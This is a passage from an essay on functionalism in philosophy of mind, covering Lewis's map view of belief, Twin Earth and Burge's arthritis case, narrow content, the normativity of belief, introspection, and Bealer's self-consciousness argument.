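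The dog and the woman fit the same number of links, so it must matter which links they fit. Another reply, which the encyclopedia also finds in Lewis and Shoemaker, is therefore to define each state by a core of especially relevant links. The first three look like a reasonable core for pain, but someone might insist that pain need not involve wanting relief, which only usually follows it. To settle this, we would have to separate the meaning of "pain" from what everybody happens to believe about pain, and the philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone could draw this distinction. Needing the distinction is awkward for Lewis, who had avoided saying that any single platitude was true by meaning. Psychofunctionalists can let psychologists choose the core links, though the psychologists may choose links that dogs lack.

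Finding a core for a particular belief is even harder. Someone who believes that Baltimore is in Maryland might infer almost anything from it, depending on what else he believes. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis suggested a way to avoid looking for one. He compared two ways of recording that one Melbourne suburb, Collingwood, is east of another, Fitzroy. A written sentence can record this and nothing else, but any piece of a map that shows it will also show something about the suburbs' shapes or borders. Lewis thought common sense leaves open whether a mind is more like the writing or the map. If it is like the map, we have beliefs "the way you have the blues, or the mumps", and the plural "beliefs" misleadingly suggests separate items.

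On the map view, Henry and the dentist can both believe that the chemist is open as long as their maps agree about the chemist, however much the maps differ elsewhere. They need not share any small inner state that has the same links in each of them. This makes the objection much weaker for beliefs. But it also means that when we say Henry went out because he believed the chemist was open, the cause is his whole system of beliefs and desires rather than a separate inner state. According to that system, the chemist is open, among many other things.

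### Twin Earth and the arthritic thigh

So far we have assumed that two people whose inner states matched in every link would have the same beliefs. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, described a case that seems to show otherwise. Twin Earth is a planet exactly like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different molecular structure, abbreviated as XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth, and his counterpart, whom Lewis calls Twoscar, lives on Twin Earth. Neither knows any chemistry. Oscar's word "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and Twoscar's refers to XYZ. So it is natural to say that Oscar believes water falls from clouds and that Twoscar, who has never come across any water, believes something else.

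Putnam was attacking an assumption he called methodological solipsism. According to the University of Washington's notes on the paper, this is the view that all psychological states are "narrow", meaning that nothing outside a person helps determine which ones he is in. If this view were true, and if knowing what a word means were a psychological state, we could find out what Oscar means by "water" by examining only Oscar.

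Tyler Burge extended the argument in 1979 with a case that doesn't involve an imaginary substance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls the patient in this case Bert. Bert has many true beliefs about arthritis, but he also thinks he has it in his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, he gives up that belief and asks what else might be wrong. He doesn't say he was using the word in his own way, so he seems to have had a false belief about arthritis.

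In a second imagined situation, Bert's body and personal history are the same up to that visit, but people around him use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including some in the thigh. When he says there that he has "arthritis" in his thigh, he speaks truly, so he is not expressing the false belief he had in the first situation. Burge concluded, in a passage quoted in MIT's *Individualism and the Mental*, that Bert now lacks "some—probably all" of the attitudes we would normally describe with the word "arthritis", even though the two situations differ only in how other people use the word.

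Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* explains that Burge reached a different conclusion from Putnam, who had said that meanings "just ain't in the head". Burge thought that thoughts are in the head, but a person's surroundings help determine which thoughts they are.

Lewis found Twin Earth less convincing. He thought that many conditions govern the word "water": it is a colourless liquid, it supports life, it is a natural kind, it is common around here, people call it "water", and so on. XYZ meets some of these conditions and not others, so nothing settles whether it counts as water. Lewis thought we would happily agree with Putnam that there is no water on Twin Earth, but would agree just as happily if an imaginary philosopher called Schmutnam invited us to say that the water there has a different chemical composition. This seems right about the word, but Lewis still accepted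 that we are *permitted* to describe Oscar and Twoscar as having different beliefs, so he needed to explain how they could.

### Roles that reach into the world, and roles that don't

A functionalist can extend the role into the environment. On such a "long-arm" theory, the causes and effects that define Oscar's belief include encounters with water, and Twoscar's belief has a different role because he encounters XYZ. To cover Bert's case, the role would have to include the way other people use "arthritis". Bealer (1997), who rejects functionalism for other reasons, points out in *Self-Consciousness* that Lewis's method allows this. The theory that supplies the roles can describe a person's surroundings and linguistic community, or even the evolutionary history of his ancestors. So Putnam and Burge have refuted only the versions of functionalism whose roles include nothing outside the body.

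A long-arm theory has difficulty explaining what Oscar and Twoscar have in common. Both come in from a long walk, say "I want some water" and head for the kitchen, and we would like to explain their behaviour in the same way. Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, connected the issue with the idea that thinking is computation. A computational process can respond only to the form of a representation, not to what it is about. If Oscar's thinking works this way, the difference between H<sub>2</sub>O and XYZ can't affect how one thought leads to the next.

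Lewis added two extreme cases. One is a brain in a bottle that matches yours but has only ever received signals from a computer. The other is an exact duplicate of you that has just formed by chance from stray atoms. Neither has encountered any of the things you have encountered. If all beliefs depended on such encounters, the brain would share none of your beliefs, and the duplicate would not yet believe anything. Lewis thought that in some good sense both believe what you do.

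The alternative is to look for a *narrow* content that Oscar and Twoscar share. The most direct way is to define inputs and outputs as activity in particular sensory receptors and motor nerves, but this is chauvinist in Block's sense. Analytic functionalists can't use this definition, because there are no common-sense platitudes about motor nerves. Philosophers also disagree about what narrow content is, and Fodor himself came to doubt that it represents anything.

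Lewis thought we could state narrow beliefs in plain English. Oscar and Twoscar both believe that the stuff they have heard of under the name "water" falls from clouds. This belief is about the world and can be true or false, but it is also partly about the believer, since each thinks of the stuff as what *he* has heard of. Lewis then derived the "wide" belief from the narrow one. Oscar believes *of water* that it falls from clouds because he has the narrow belief and water is what he has heard of under that name. Twoscar has the same narrow belief, but the stuff he has heard of is XYZ, so his wide belief is about XYZ. Similarly, Bert in both communities believes that his thigh has the disease he has heard of under the name "arthritis". The belief is false in one community and true in the other because they use the name for different diseases.

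Lewis's proposal also explains why Bert defers so readily to his doctor, who knows better than he does which disease is called "arthritis". But it seems to treat some thoughts as being about words when they are not. A man who worries about arthritis in his thigh is worrying about his leg, and a thirsty dog wants water without knowing any name for it. Lewis could reply that thinkers can also be connected to water by seeing or tasting it, so that the dog wants the stuff in front of it. That reply requires a different description for each sort of thinker, which makes it harder to say what they all share when they want water.

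### What follows and what ought to follow

Suppose Henry believes that the dentist opens at nine and that it is now 9:30. He will probably conclude that the dentist is open. He also *ought* to conclude this, and if he concludes that the dentist is closed, he has made a mistake. A jammed lock, by contrast, has not reasoned badly. Donald Davidson and John McDowell thought that beliefs and desires are connected by rational relations like the ones in Henry's case. When we explain what Henry did by his beliefs and desires, we show that it made sense by standards of good reasoning, which we don't learn from experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they concluded that we can't expect these relations to match the causal relations among inner states. In their view, behaviour has causes and even follows laws, but those laws belong to sciences such as neuroscience and don't mention beliefs.

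Many functionalists reply that the supposed norms are idealized descriptions. Boyle's law describes how a gas would behave under ideal conditions, not how it ought to behave. Similarly, "people believe the obvious consequences of what they believe" might describe what normal people do when they are attentive, sober and not in a hurry. This reply explains how a principle can be useful even though nobody lives up to it, but not why we criticize Henry for falling short of it when we wouldn't criticize a gas for deviating from Boyle's law.

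Others accept that we use norms to decide what someone believes, but see no conflict with causal explanation. If inner states cause one another in a pattern that roughly follows the norms, ordinary evidence can confirm that someone has the beliefs we attribute to him. The norms may also be quite weak, for example that people don't generally hold obvious contradictions. Stich went further, arguing that we rely on similarity to ourselves rather than on rationality. A gambler who bets on red because black has come up six times in a row is reasoning badly, but we can easily see what he believes because we feel the same temptation.

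Lewis thought that standards of rationality help to define beliefs and desires, and that this was compatible with treating these states as inner causes. On his view, common sense is a theory of imperfect rationality, which allows for double-think and bad inferences but limits what people can want for its own sake. Wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake, to use G. E. M. Anscombe's example, would be unintelligible. A behaviourist uses these standards to attribute to a person whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of how he is disposed to behave. Lewis used them to determine the content of a real inner state, by asking which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of the behaviour that the state typically causes.

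Lewis also gave a reason for wanting narrow content, using an example from Kripke. Pierre has heard that a city called "Londres" is pretty. He later lives in an ugly city called "London" and never learns that it is the same city. He believes of one city both that it is pretty and that it isn't, yet he is an excellent logician and has made no mistake. We would have to call him irrational if we judged his beliefs by what they are about, but they are consistent if we judge them by how he thinks of the city, and he only lacks information.

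Bealer suggests that functionalists could also add "psychologically normal" to the theory as another term for Lewis's method to define. But this would not capture what Davidson and McDowell meant, because "normal" only describes how people reason, and a normal gambler may reason in ways he ought not to. Functionalists have therefore not explained why people ought to reason well. It is less clear that they need to, since a theory of what beliefs are can leave that question open. The objection succeeds only if being subject to such standards is part of being a belief *and* no causal pattern is enough to make a state subject to them. Lewis's account gives some reason to doubt the second claim.

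### Noticing a headache

Henry knows that his tooth aches even while he lies still in the dark. Strict behaviourism has difficulty explaining this, because it treats his toothache as a set of facts about what he would do in various conditions. His friend learns such facts by watching him, so Henry should have to learn them in the same way, or at best by predicting what he is about to do.

Lewis gave a simple alternative in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*. He held that an experience is open to introspection if it reliably causes further experiences about it, at the same time or later, and that having one of these is being aware of the first experience. Henry's ache causes him to be aware of it, so he needs no evidence from his behaviour to know that he has it.

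If the ache and the awareness are two states, however, it seems that one could occur without the other. Many philosophers have thought that nobody can wrongly believe he is in pain. Armstrong argued that this is incompatible with defining pain by its causes and effects, and concluded that introspection can go wrong. Lewis said in his 1972 paper that he did not know whether it can. But he showed that the definitions could rule out such mistakes, given three suppositions:

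1. One of the platitudes is that the belief that one is in pain never occurs without pain.
2. This platitude isn't one of those that may turn out false while most of the others are true.
3. It is so important that states which ever violate it don't even come close to fitting common-sense psychology.

Suppose the state that usually plays the role of believing one is in pain occurs without the state that usually plays the role of pain. By the third supposition, these states no longer fit the theory well enough to be called "belief that one is in pain" and "pain", so the person has not wrongly believed that he was in pain. But because the theory defines all mental states together, he has no other mental states either.

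Lewis neither accepted nor rejected these suppositions, but there is a good reason to reject them. An anxious patient with a numb jaw might cry out that the drill hurts, then admit that he felt only the vibration. It is much more plausible that he made a mistake than that he had no mind. If we assign states to roles for a whole species, as Lewis sometimes did, the patient's one mistake would seem to show that no human being had ever been in pain. Lewis did show that functionalism is consistent with infallible introspection, but this kind of guarantee concerns only what we are willing to call a belief. It doesn't give Henry any better access to his toothache.

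Alvin Goldman raised a different problem in 1993. Suppose Henry wakes up with a headache. He knows at once that it is a headache, though he may not know what caused it and it has not yet made him do anything. If a headache is defined by its causes and effects, it is hard to see how he could recognize it so quickly. He would have to know what the state *would* do in other conditions. Since its effects include other mental states, which are also defined by their causes and effects, he would have to identify those too, and then the states that define them. Goldman called this a "combinatorial explosion". Pust (2010) replied in *Two kinds of representational functionalism* that the argument is devastating only to an implausible version of the theory.

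The implausible assumption seems to be that Henry must work out a state's role to recognize the state. We can recognize a thing by one feature even if another makes it what it is, as Putnam had pointed out about hot stoves. A headache might simply trigger the belief that one has a headache, through whatever neural state occupies the role. Some of Goldman's critics, including Armstrong, added that we seem to know about causes and dispositions without inference in other cases too.

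Goldman could give the obvious answer that Henry recognizes his headache by how it feels. But Goldman also argued that we can imagine a creature that matches us in every functional respect but has no felt qualities. Chalmers (1993), in *Self-Ascription Without Qualia*, used this creature to challenge that answer. The creature would say it had a headache whenever we would, and by the same process, so even someone who believes in felt qualities should doubt that they are needed to explain how people come to make such reports.

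Shoemaker used the immediacy of self-knowledge to support functionalism. On his view, pain is defined partly by its tendency to make someone believe he is in pain, provided that he has the concept of pain and considers the question. That belief is in turn defined partly by being directly caused by pain. If so, he doesn't need to observe his pain to believe he has it. The conditions about having the concept and considering the question allow dogs and babies to be in pain without having beliefs about it.

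### Aware of what?

Bealer argued that functionalists can't define self-awareness at all. His argument is about what happens when we apply Lewis's method to words inside a "that" clause:

1. A theory of the mind must include principles about self-awareness, such as "if someone is in pain and introspects, he is aware that he is in pain".
2. "In pain" occurs twice in this principle, once for the person's state and once for what he is aware of. Lewis's method replaces both with the same variable, giving "if someone is in *x* and introspects, he is aware that he is in *x*".
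3. For a role functionalist, the variables stand for the states that occupy the roles. In Henry, *x* is the firing of C-fibres.
4. So the definition implies that when Henry is in pain and introspects, he is aware that his C-fibres are firing.
5. But Henry is aware that he is in pain. If he has never studied physiology, he isn't aware of anything about C-fibres, unless being in pain *is* having firing C-fibres, which role functionalists deny.

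A functionalist could leave the second "in pain" as it is, but then the definition of a mental state would contain a mental word and be circular. She could instead leave out all principles of this sort, but Bealer objects that self-awareness is part of what the theory is supposed to describe. Any states that fit the full theory also fit the shortened one, so the firing of C-fibres would still count as something Henry could be aware of.

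An occupant functionalist, who thinks that Henry's pain is the firing of his C-fibres, could reply that Henry is aware of the firing without knowing it by that name, just as Smart's peasant can report a brain process. Bealer answers that Henry is aware of *being in pain*. For Lewis, this is a property that Henry shares with the Martian, so it isn't the firing of C-fibres.

Lewis wanted the full theory to treat belief as one state that relates people to whatever they believe. The word "pain" then appears inside the description of what Henry believes, which Bealer identifies as the source of the problem. A small theory could avoid this by treating "the belief that one is in pain" as a single term with its own letter, as the toy theory does with the belief that one is injured.

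In *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, McCullagh offers a way round this problem. He proposes that a self-conscious creature identifies her own states by roles that states could also play in creatures with simpler minds. We could first define pain by what it does in an animal that feels pain but never thinks about it. When someone in pain introspects, he is aware of being in a state with that role, so we can define his awareness without mentioning C-fibres or using the word "pain" before it has been defined. This fits the natural idea that dogs were in pain long before anyone reflected on it.

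Bealer had already considered definitions in stages and found a problem with the last stage. People can be aware of being self-aware, as well as of pain, and no simpler creature has a state with that role. His objection therefore still has some force against a complete definition of self-awareness, but much less against a definition of pain. Michael Tooley proposed a different repair, but Bealer replied in *The self-consciousness argument* that Tooley's definitions are non-reductive and give up the materialist solution that made functionalism attractive.

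Bealer concludes that mental properties are basic and non-physical. This doesn't follow from the argument about self-awareness alone, because one could instead conclude that being in pain is a physical property. He rules this out by rejecting the identity theory on other grounds, which few followers of Armstrong would accept.

Båve (2017), in *Self-Consciousness and Reductive Functionalism*, agrees that Bealer has refuted the standard versions of functionalism but thinks that other versions escape his argument. Bealer assumes that when Henry thinks he is in pain, the concept he uses contributes the *property* of being in pain to his thought. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept instead gets its content from its role in thinking, which includes what leads people to apply it and what they infer when they do. A functionalist who accepts this has no reason to include the firing of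 C-fibres in the content of Henry's thought. But she has to say which inferences determine a concept's content, because Henry and his dentist draw different conclusions from the thought "I am in pain".
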